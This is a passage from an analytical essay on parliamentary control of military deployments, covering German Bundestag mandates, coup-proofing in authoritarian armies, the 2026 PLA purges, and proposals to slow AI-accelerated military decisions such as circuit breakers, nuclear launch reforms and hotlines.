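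In May 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's consent before German soldiers served on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey in 2003. Consent was necessary, even if no shots had been fired, once there was concrete evidence that German soldiers would probably be drawn into armed operations. The judges would check the government's assessment of that risk themselves. The aircraft carried radar and no weapons, but Turkey wanted them there because it might be attacked.

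The court refused the Free Democrats' emergency request in March 2003, and the flights ended that April. The party won on the principle five years later, too late to affect the flights.

The second case began on 26 February 2011, during the uprising in Libya. Two German military transport aircraft, with armed soldiers on board, landed at a desert airfield near Nafurah and flew out 132 people. The Greens thought the Bundestag should have voted, at least afterwards. In September 2015 the court decided that the rescue counted as an armed deployment, but that the government could order it alone because the danger was imminent. Because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could influence it, the government did not have to seek consent later, but it did have to give the Bundestag a prompt and full account.

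The judges reasoned that a vote exists so that members can stop an operation. That reasoning also means that the fastest operations never come to a vote, much as the American raid on Venezuela was over before the Senate could act.

### Where soldiers are missing from the picture

The act defines a deployment by what happens to soldiers, so it is hard to apply to war conducted through machines. A military hacker at a desk near Bonn who disables a foreign power station has not gone abroad and carries no weapon, so on a literal reading the hacker needs no mandate. But the requirement for a mandate comes from the constitution, so the act can't narrow it, and the court interprets doubtful cases in the Bundestag's favour. A cyberattack that caused as much damage as a bombing raid would probably need the Bundestag's consent.

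Getting that consent would be difficult because a public debate would warn the target, which could then close the hole in the network. The act's exception for secrecy covers only rescues. The act also exempts preparation and planning, and the government could argue that planting software in a foreign network is preparation. German soldiers reportedly broke into an Afghan mobile phone network in 2015 to help find a kidnapped aid worker. Germany already had a mandate for its troops in Afghanistan, so the incident did not show what the rule would require without one.

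The ceiling on soldiers limits autonomous weapons much less than it limits infantry, because under a mandate for 300 people, those 300 could operate thousands of drones. The application must also describe the forces' capabilities, so members could ask whether a weapon selects its own targets, and for how long. They would have to ask before the vote, because they can't write the answer into the mandate themselves.

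NATO's shared air defence raises the question of when fighting is likely enough to require a Bundestag mandate. In December 2012 the Bundestag approved sending up to 400 soldiers to run Patriot missile batteries in Turkey, which feared attacks from Syria. In 2023 Germany stationed Patriots in south-eastern Poland, close to the war in Ukraine, without a mandate, reasoning that they were protecting an ally at peace. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Dutch fighters helped shoot some down, and German Patriots there went on alert. An incident like this makes it harder to argue that the next crew is not expected to fire.

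The act applies only to German forces, so the government needs no mandate under it to let the United States fly missions from American bases in Germany. Starmer told MPs that Germany, too, was prepared to enable American action against Iranian missiles. The first of the two British bills would go further than German law on the use of bases.

### An intruder at night

Suppose an ally on NATO's eastern border has set its air defences to fire automatically. British and German soldiers jointly run one of the radars that feed the system. At 2:10 a.m. an aircraft crosses the border with its transponder off. The software classifies it as an attack drone, and at 2:12 a missile destroys it. The aircraft was a surveillance plane that had strayed off course, and all six crew members are dead.

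| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier, when the radar crew left home | Ministers decided, and the convention called for no vote | The Bundestag had to consent if the crew could expect to be drawn into fighting; otherwise ministers decided |
| 2:10 to 2:12 a.m. | Nobody in London has a decision to make | Nobody in Berlin has a decision to make |
| The next morning | The prime minister may send jets to defend the ally, and makes a statement when the Commons next sits | The government may keep the crew in place because danger is imminent, and informs the Bundestag |
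| The next two weeks | By convention, a vote if Britain plans to attack | If there was no mandate and the crew stays, the government must ask for one |
| What parliament can still stop | Nothing by law, though it can remove the government | German participation, by refusing or revoking consent |

Neither parliament can undo the shot. The ally's own government chose the automatic setting, perhaps after consulting NATO commanders, and the British and German governments did not necessarily have a veto. Both parliaments had their last useful chance to act before the radar crew left. If fighting was likely, the German parliament had a legal right to decide whether the crew went, and it could have refused unless the ally kept a person in charge of firing. British MPs could have asked whether a person would be in charge, but ministers would not have needed their agreement to send the crew.

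The German power to withdraw also has a drawback. If the Bundestag pulled its soldiers out the following week, the ally might lose a radar while it was waiting for retaliation. Something similar happened in March 2011, when Germany stayed out of NATO's Libya operation and its crews stopped flying on the alliance's radar aircraft there, so allies had to cover for them. The best argument against the German rule is that a country that supplies part of a shared system can weaken all of it by leaving. But the ally's automatic setting can draw Germany into a conflict without a German decision. Agreeing on both withdrawal and automatic settings before anyone deploys would be better than voting afterwards.

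### How long consent takes

German votes have been fairly quick. These five missions differ widely in size and urgency.

| Mission | Clock starts | Bundestag votes | Days | Maximum number of soldiers | Length of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led campaign after the September 11 attacks | Cabinet decision, 7 November 2001 | 16 November | 9 | 3,900 | 12 months |
| Radar aircraft over Afghanistan | Cabinet decision, 23 March 2011 | 25 March | 2 | 300 | 10 months |
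| Campaign against Islamic State | Cabinet decision, 1 December 2015 | 4 December | 3 | 1,200 | 13 months |
| Kabul evacuation | First flight, 16 August 2021 | 25 August | 9, with the mission under way | 600 | About 5 weeks |
| Protecting ships in the Red Sea | Launch of the EU mission, 19 February 2024 | 23 February | 4 | 700 | 12 months |

The hardest vote was in 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied it to a vote of confidence and won by 336 votes to 326, two more than he needed. The Bundestag seems never to have refused a government's request. That could mean members do as their leaders ask, or that governments don't propose missions the Bundestag might reject.

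The 2015 mission can be compared directly with Britain's, because the Commons voted on Syria in the same week. British jets were already flying over Iraq from a base in Cyprus, and they struck Syria on the night of the vote. German jets flew their first reconnaissance mission on 8 January, 38 days after the cabinet's decision. The Bundestag took three of those days, and most of the rest went on preparing aircraft and a base in Turkey.

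The German frigate Hessen left port for the Red Sea on 8 February 2024, before the Bundestag voted on the mission, because sailing towards a mission counts as preparation. On 26 February, three days after the vote, it fired two missiles at what turned out to be an American drone, and both missed. It shot down two Houthi drones the next day. A British destroyer had been shooting down drones there since December, ten weeks earlier, but waiting for the Bundestag's vote accounts for only four days of that gap. The requirement that Germany act through an organisation such as the EU or NATO probably caused more of the delay, because it made it harder for Germany to join the loose American-led coalition that Britain was in.

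These examples can't show how many missions German governments never proposed because they expected a long argument or a lost vote. They also don't include a case in which a few hours would have decided the outcome, though the act lets the government proceed before parliament votes in such cases.

A Bundestag vote on the Strait of Hormuz would be among the least urgent. Britain and France have been planning a naval mission there since April 2026 to clear mines and reassure shipping, and Germany is among at least ten European NATO countries expected to contribute, according to Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*. German ships would probably need a mandate because Iran has threatened to respond to any warship in the strait. In late October the mission had still not begun because the fighting had not stopped.

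## Whether faster war favours authoritarian governments

In 2015 the Bundestag took three days to approve a mission against Islamic State. On 22 February 2022, Russia's upper house took less than a day to approve the use of troops abroad, by 153 votes to none, and the invasion of Ukraine began two days later. Faster war would seem to favour rulers whose parliaments never object, and rulers who face few legal limits on handing decisions to machines.

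As early as the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracies were bad at foreign policy because they could not keep secrets or stick patiently to a plan. A modern version of this worry can start from Annett's argument that acting at the tempo of AI brings more advantage than waiting for countries to agree on norms. She doesn't compare types of government, but if she is right, the states with the fewest limits should gain the most.

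Elected leaders also often go to war without a legislative vote. Trump attacked Iran without asking Congress, and a British prime minister may legally go to war without asking Parliament, so an autocrat saves less time at the start of a war than a comparison of constitutions suggests. What happens inside the armed forces once the war has begun probably matters more.

### Armies built to prevent coups

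Many authoritarian rulers have more to fear from their own officers than from a foreign army. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that they therefore organise their forces to guard against coups, even when a foreign enemy is also dangerous. A ruler can often recover from a bad start to a war or a rebellion in a distant province, because both usually leave time to adapt, but a coup is over quickly and the ruler rarely gets a second chance. Scholars call the precautions against it coup-proofing.

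| | Army built to win wars | Army built to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Goes to officers who do well in war or training | Goes to loyal officers, and success in battle can harm a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, including large units | Restricted, especially near the capital |
| Command | Field commanders make many decisions, in one clear chain | Headquarters decides even tactical matters, and the ruler may control key units personally |
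| Information | Units share it with each other and with their superiors | Units can't easily talk to each other, and officers hide bad news |

Software that speeds up targeting helps an army much more when local commanders can approve strikes than when the capital has to. Suppose that finding and checking a target takes an hour, and that software cuts this to two minutes. If a local commander approves the strike in five minutes, the total falls from 65 minutes to 7, so the army acts about nine times as fast. If the army has to wait 45 minutes for an answer from the capital, the total falls from 105 minutes to 47, which is only a little over twice as fast.

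This does not apply to every dictatorship. Talmadge expects coup-proofing where political institutions are weak and the army and government have a history of conflict. Her main comparison is between North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975. The North was a single-party state whose army came close to her model of one built for war. The South's leaders feared their officers, who overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. She uses the same four practices in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) to explain why authoritarian armies sometimes fight very well.

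A strong external threat can also lead a regime to give up some central control over its forces. Iran's decentralised strategy in 2026 kept its units fighting after the supreme leader died, but the president could not stop them.

### Machines do not mutiny

A ruler could avoid the 45-minute wait without having to trust his officers by letting software approve the strike under rules written in the capital. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, thinks autocracies will find such automation attractive because they don't trust their people. He expects democracies to want military AI too, because it puts fewer soldiers at risk. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* likewise describes both kinds of government trying to replace soldiers with machines.

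Soldiers sometimes disobey their rulers, which drones would not do. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and in June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group turned its columns towards Moscow. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) raised the possibility that authoritarian regimes would use autonomous weapons against their own populations to stay in power. A ruler might therefore buy such weapons mainly for use at home, and their speed in a foreign war would be a side benefit.

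Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. But they expect risky automation mainly from countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and an elected government can have that doubt too.

Relying on a few trusted people makes a ruler vulnerable to them. A plot that once needed thousands of soldiers might need only the thirty programmers who can change the software. Horowitz also points out that armed forces will have to recruit and promote people who understand both military operations and how particular AI systems work. A regime that holds back its most capable officers will probably find these people hard to keep.

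Automation also does not improve the reports fed into it. During the Cold War, the Soviet leadership had the KGB, its intelligence service, develop a computer program called VRYAN. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the program compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to report information that matched what the leaders already believed. The program turned this information into numbers that confirmed the leaders' fears, and the leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers more than they would have trusted an argument. In November 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness because it feared that a NATO exercise was the start of a real attack.

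By Talmadge's criteria, the Soviet Union of 1983 should have been fairly safe from coups, so officers evidently can start telling leaders what they want to hear even when a dictator doesn't fear being overthrown. Two democracies also produced slanted intelligence, which helped to start the Iraq war of 2003.

The Soviet Union's other famous piece of nuclear automation, Dead Hand, is some evidence against the idea that dictatorships want machines for speed. Accounts of it differ, but former Soviet officers said that its purpose was to calm their own leaders. If retaliation was certain even after they were dead, the leaders could take more time to decide instead of launching at the first ambiguous warning. After detecting a nuclear explosion, the system would reportedly have waited between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to stop.

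### Do democracies win more wars?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that authoritarian governments had a poor record in wars between states from 1816 to 1987. This suggests that quick, unchecked decisions are not a great advantage in war.

| Type of government | Wars it started: won and lost | Share won | Wars started against it: won and lost | Share won |
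|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 and 1 | 93% | 12 and 7 | 63% |
| Oligarchy | 21 and 15 | 58% | 18 and 27 | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 21 and 14 | 60% | 16 and 31 | 34% |

Their first explanation was that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative and better leadership. Their second was that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they are more likely to lose office if they lose a war and because open debate exposes bad plans. If the second explanation is right, a faster crisis threatens this advantage, because choosing wars carefully takes time.

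Critics soon objected that many of these wars were poor tests. A democracy that was much richer than its opponent, or that fought alongside a powerful dictatorship, might have won under any form of government. The Second World War counts as a victory for Britain and the United States, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army. Without such cases, few wars remain, and the type of government seems to make little difference to who wins.

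Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data. They had left out wars that ended in a draw and had grouped countries that joined a war later with those that were in it from the start. When Downes counted draws and put the joiners in a separate category, democracies were not significantly more likely to win. There are so few cases that adding just five draws to the 15 wars that democracies started would cut their share of victories from 93 percent to 70 percent.

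One of the missing draws was the American war in Vietnam. Downes finds that senior officials knew escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson went ahead partly because he believed that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his social programme, the Great Society. The debate had produced an accurate forecast, but the prospect of facing voters made him more willing to escalate.

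Reiter and Stam replied to Downes in an exchange that autumn, *Correspondence* (2009), and the argument about the numbers isn't settled. But even Downes's result gives little support to the claim that faster war favours authoritarian governments, because he finds only that democracies have no reliable advantage, not that authoritarian governments have one.

The length of a war may matter as well. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies appear less likely to win as wars go on. This may be partly because the easiest victories are also the quickest, and democracies may pick easy wars. The finding therefore doesn't establish that faster operations would favour democracies, even if they made wars shorter.

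### China's party committees

Commanders in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which serves the Communist Party, have to consult more people than one might expect under a lone ruler. The PLA's larger units have party committees that decide major questions collectively, and each commander shares authority with a political commissar of equal standing. In an emergency, the commander may act first and report to the committee later, similar to the exception for imminent danger in German law.

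It is hard to tell from outside how much command by committee slows the PLA. The Chinese army fought effectively in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962, and Talmadge thinks both wars fit her view that a single-party state can risk building an army for war. She also argues that political interference doesn't always ruin an army, because its effect depends on its purpose. But committees directing infantry in the mountains had hours to meet, which a committee on a warship under missile attack would not have.

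China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers describe software that would read the battlefield and suggest plans to commanders. Such software may appeal to the PLA partly because it doubts its officers. For about a decade its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software might help with most of these, but an officer who can't judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong.

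Horowitz and colleagues saw a particular danger in nuclear warning. American officials worried most about a false alarm, whereas Chinese officials worried more about missing a real surprise attack, and China was investing in AI partly to avoid that. Any detector set to catch fainter signs of an attack will also react to more things that aren't attacks. Horowitz and colleagues added that official enthusiasm for AI, along with an older Chinese belief in victory through scientific planning, might lead officials to trust its output too much. They wrote in 2019, so this is evidence of early Chinese thinking and may not describe China's current systems.

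In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for human control of weapons that use AI, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Communist Party has its own reason to mean this, because a party committee can no more control a weapon that picks its own targets than it can a disobedient colonel. The party would probably be more willing to adopt decision-support software, which could let headquarters see what a regiment sees and overrule it. But if the Americans jammed Chinese communications during a war over Taiwan, the party would face pressure to use autonomous weapons, because only weapons able to act alone would keep working.

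### The purges

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and had seven members in 2022. According to Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, citing Reuters, the latest purges began in 2023 in the Rocket Force, the branch that controls China's ballistic missiles. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post that October. In October 2025 the party expelled two more members of the commission, He Weidong and Miao Hua.

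On 24 January 2026 Chinese authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. In August China's legislature removed both men from the state Central Military Commission, leaving two active members, one of them Xi Jinping, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the party expelled both men from its ranks and from the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

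China's leadership accused the two top generals it expelled of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, said they had undermined Xi's authority and done "immense damage" to combat effectiveness (Mahmud, *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which of these charges counted most, which matters because leaders can dismiss generals for different reasons. A leader who wants to win wars should dismiss corrupt ones. American intelligence had reportedly concluded by early 2024 that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel, a problem no targeting software can fix. A leader who fears his generals would also dismiss them, and might then keep every important decision for himself.

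In Talmadge's theory, single-party states are nearly as safe from coups as stable democracies, while personalist regimes, in which neither the army nor the party can make decisions independently of the ruler, are among the most likely to fear coups. China may be moving from single-party towards personalist rule, although the purges alone can't prove it.

The commission can meet faster with two active members than with seven, but it has lost Liu, whose staff was central to planning and coordinating operations, and Zhang, who fought in border clashes with Vietnam and was one of the few senior officers with combat experience. Their successors will know what happened to them. An officer who discovers faulty missiles in his brigade now has a reason to report them, because hiding them could look like corruption, and a reason to keep quiet, because somebody powerful approved the purchase. In August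 the military asked the public to report wrongdoing in the Rocket Force's purchasing, including purchases of food and medical equipment, presumably because its own reporting does not work well.

### Russia in 2022

Vladimir Putin discussed his plans to invade Ukraine with very few people, but the decision wasn't quick. Russian forces gathered near the border for months, and American officials warned publicly of an attack. Putin questioned his security council on television on 21 February 2022, when it was too late for a useful argument. When the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly.

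The secrecy hurt the army as well. Many soldiers learned they were going to war a day or less before it began, and their units had not prepared for serious resistance because the plan assumed little. Russian forces left the Kyiv region after about five weeks. A commentary from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center connected the invasion with research on coup-proofing, which might explain why Russia's advantage in weapons counted for less than many observers had expected. Ukraine's resistance and Western help also explain a good deal, and there is no way to test how the invasion would have gone if the Russian general staff had felt free to object.

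Putin's political system spared him a parliamentary debate before he invaded Ukraine, but the debate would have taken perhaps a week, and the build-up took months. He had nobody who would tell him that the plan was bad.

### A comparison nobody has made

Deciding quickly, acting quickly and deciding well are separate abilities. No published study seems to have measured whether the type of government affects how fast or how well an army works with AI. Reiter and Stam studied wars only up to 1987, and Talmadge studied armies without such software. A proper test would need records of when leaders made each decision, what they had been told beforehand, and how long forces took to carry it out. Authoritarian governments are especially unlikely to release such records.

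The public record so far suggests that faster war does not favour authoritarian governments, at least in how quickly they can act. Elected governments ran the fast AI-assisted bombing campaigns in Gaza and Iran, and neither legislatures nor the laws of war kept the daily number of targets low. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no Chinese campaign to compare with these.

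## Proposals to slow decisions down

Armed forces spend heavily on saving time, but a smaller group of officials, officers and scholars wants to add slack, which is time deliberately built into a process so that leaders can check, consult and reconsider. Their proposals would add it in machines, in the staffs that use them, among leaders, or between states. Many resemble the automatic trading pauses on stock markets, whose record can be examined.

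### Circuit breakers on the stock market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment firm's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose price follows the main share index. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price. According to the two regulators that investigated, fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them back and forth to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

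At 2:45:28 p.m. a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. Individual shares had no similar protection, and a few sold for one cent or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The United States had used them for the whole market since 1988, but they did not stop the fall in 2010, because after 2:30 p.m. only a 20 percent drop would have halted trading and the market fell about half that far. Regulators then added breakers for individual stocks and lowered the threshold for the market, so that a 7 percent fall now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The market kept working, though nobody knows how it would have behaved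 without the halts.

China had a worse experience with stock-market trading halts. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Investors who feared being locked in apparently hurried to sell as prices neared the limit. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator withdrew the rule. Combatants can also rush to act before a pause. In 2006 Israel carried out about 90 percent of its cluster-bomb strikes on Lebanon in the last three days before the ceasefire, according to Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief.

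A financial exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same instant because every order passes through its computers, and it can undo some of the damage. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, points out in *Army of None* (2018) that war has no referee to call a time-out. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members can veto the demand, and the Council cannot directly halt both armies. A government can pause only its own forces, which is risky if the enemy keeps fighting.

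### What a minute of waiting costs

A small model shows how large that risk can be. Suppose that sensors report an attack, and a leader can respond now or wait to see whether the report proves false. The expected cost of waiting *t* minutes is

pLt + (1 − p)W·exp(−kt)

Here *p* is the chance that the attack is real and *L* is the loss per minute of waiting if it is. *W* is the cost of responding to an attack that never happened, and *k* is the rate at which checks expose false alarms. The first part of the sum grows with every minute, while the second shrinks. The cost is lowest when

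t = ln[(1 − p)Wk / (pL)] / k

or at zero if this gives a negative number. The table uses invented values, with an even chance that the attack is real (p = 0.5) and a mistaken response that costs 100. At k = 0.2, checks expose half of all false alarms in about 3.5 minutes.

| Case | L | k | Best wait | Chance of a false alarm if the leader then responds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow losses | 2 | 0.2 | 11.5 minutes | 9% | 17 |
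| Faster opponent | 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 minutes | 33% | 42 |
| Faster opponent, better sensors | 10 | 0.4 | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 30 |
| Very fast opponent | 20 | 0.2 | None | 50% | 50 |

The second row shows the main objection to slowing down. If the opponent destroys five times as much each minute, the leader should wait only 3.5 minutes and then respond, even though there is still a one in three chance that nobody has attacked. If losses then double, the leader shouldn't wait at all. A law that forced every leader to wait ten minutes would be sensible in the first case and very damaging in the last.

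But governments can change *L* and *k*. Forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, lower the loss from waiting. Better sensing makes the 3.5-minute wait in the third row more useful, though it doesn't lengthen the best wait. An opponent's AI could raise *L* by finding targets faster, and a leader's own AI could raise *k* by comparing a radar track with every filed flight plan in seconds. Amoroso and colleagues' doubt applies here, because officers also need time to check the AI.

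The best waiting time also depends on how likely the leader initially thinks a real attack is. If that probability, *p*, is only 10 percent, the best wait against the faster opponent rises from 3.5 minutes to more than 14. Petrov reasoned in 1983 that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, which was a reason to begin with a low *p*.

The model is too simple. It spreads losses evenly over time, whereas incoming nuclear missiles destroy nothing until they land and then destroy a great deal at once. It also treats the opponent as fixed, but an opponent who knows that a leader will wait 11 minutes may plan an attack that does its damage in 10. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch, and if *W* were 1,000 instead of 100, the best wait against the faster opponent would be 15 minutes.

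### Machines that stop themselves

Weapons that return to a safe state by themselves are an old idea. The Hague Convention of 1907 required anchored sea mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and unanchored ones within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Many governments signed it, but drifting mines still sank ships in the First World War. A captain who met a mine had no safe way to check whether it was harmless.

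A 1996 treaty set similar rules for land mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and nearly all the rest should stop working within 120 days as their batteries run down. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. A congressional audit later reported that a contractor had found almost 2,000 unexploded ones in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors, far more than the test record had suggested. The mechanism evidently worked most of the time, but the mines that failed to destroy themselves could still make an area dangerous.

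The Pentagon has adopted limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons can operate. An opponent can't verify most of these limits because they are set in software, and a government could show inspectors one version and load another later. A limit is easier to check if it affects behaviour that others can see. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones at least 50 km from their shared border, each could watch for violations on radar.

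A pause can fail if the person who ends it does not realise what the system will do next. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Scharre recounts that the army then kept Patriot launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until somebody made them ready. This worked as designed until 2 April, when a crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and an officer ordered the launchers to ready. The officer did not realise that this order also gave permission to shoot. The system was still set to fire automatically, and it launched missiles that killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

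The safe state may help an enemy. If drones fly home when they lose contact with their operators, an enemy can send them away by jamming the signal. An air-defence battery that switches itself off when its readings are unclear leaves a city undefended. Designers therefore have to choose a different safe state for each weapon, and some weapons, such as a missile seconds from impact, may not have one.

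### Second opinions in the staff

A mandatory second assessment slows the people who prepare a decision. If each analyst misses a tenth of all mistakes, two who work independently will together miss a hundredth. But if the second mostly trusts the first, the pair will still miss nearly a tenth.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The lead pilot had identified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement. Each pilot seems to have relied on the other to make sure the identification was right.

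A second analyst who relies on the same database as the first can miss the same error. If the officials' account of Minab is right, a second review based on the same old record of the school would probably not have caught the mistake. A useful second assessment needs a different source, such as a recent photograph or a public map. American missile warning has long relied on separate sources in this way, as the false alarm of 1979 showed.

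A second review of fixed targets would take fairly little staff time, since nine analysts could spend five minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day. It is harder to verify that the analysts really look. Supervisors could plant known mistakes among the real targets, much as airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake bombs into baggage scans. Armed forces often require extra approval for sensitive strikes, but a targeting staff that is behind schedule will want to drop such tests.

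Other proposals give somebody the job of disagreeing. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against whatever its analysts believed. The unit's head reportedly warned superiors several times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon start a war, but they did not change their minds. Such roles may disappoint partly because the disagreement is assigned. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups thought more creatively when a member really disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate. Kennedy's extra days in 1962 were useful partly because his advisers did disagree.

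### Who can launch, and when

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent. Officers have to confirm that the order is genuine, and launch crews work in pairs, but none of them votes on whether to attack. Since 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly allowed a nuclear first strike. In 2018, the law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would certify that an order to strike first was valid and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

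Congress has adopted neither proposal. The closest thing to a test came informally in August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, when the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. No such order came, and Schlesinger probably had no legal power to block one.

Consultation suits a first strike because the president chooses when to begin. It helps much less when the president believes missiles are already on the way. The most important reform for that case is to stop relying on launch under attack, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president who gave up this option could lose about 400 missiles in their silos but would still have submarines to retaliate with. The decision could then wait until warheads had landed or the warning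 had proved false.

Britain has gone furthest in slowing the decision to launch. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and in 1998 it announced that the one on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire. In the model's terms, Britain has made *L* small, because an attack on its territory would not destroy the submarine. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but kept the ability to do it. China is apparently moving the other way. For decades it usually kept its warheads separate from its missiles, but according to the Pentagon it is now building the ability to launch on warning.

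Defenders of launch under attack reasonably argue that an enemy who is sure a president will wait could count on destroying the silos, and might also hope to kill the president and cut the communications that carry the launch order. Submarines solve only part of this problem, because someone must still be alive to command them and able to reach them. A government that wants to wait therefore has to spend money on protecting communications and the president's successors as well as on submarines.

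Outsiders cannot verify a promise to wait. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could tell whether the other had done so. Inspectors could check that warheads were in storage and not on missiles. But in a crisis each government might hurry to put them back before the other did, which would look like preparation for war, much as mobilisation did in 1914. Inspections have also become harder to arrange because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

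Governments can still take some steps alone. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by doing the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. The American missiles were already due for retirement, but the bombers were not, and they have stayed off routine nuclear alert since.

### Hotlines and rules for incidents

In October 1962 American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link the following June. It carried text rather than speech because a written message gives leaders time to think and is harder to mistranslate.

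The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the Liberty, and American carriers sent planes to help. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to the ship and were not joining the war. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking this.

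A hotline helps only if the other side answers. The Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry have had a telephone link since 2008, but on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart. Messages also have to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and officers activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the information had not been passed on to the radar crews.

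Agreements on military incidents are meant to reduce the number of decisions that leaders have to make. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not aim guns at each other in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s explain some of the fall, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened again.

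Compliance with the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was easy to verify because a captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. It could work for visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed boat may come to another vessel. But that vessel's crew would find it nearly impossible to check limits on how the boat's software classifies what it detects. No governments have yet adopted such an agreement.

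### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The newest proposal covers software that causes trouble without anyone's order. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed it in New York shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. It included having each government tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

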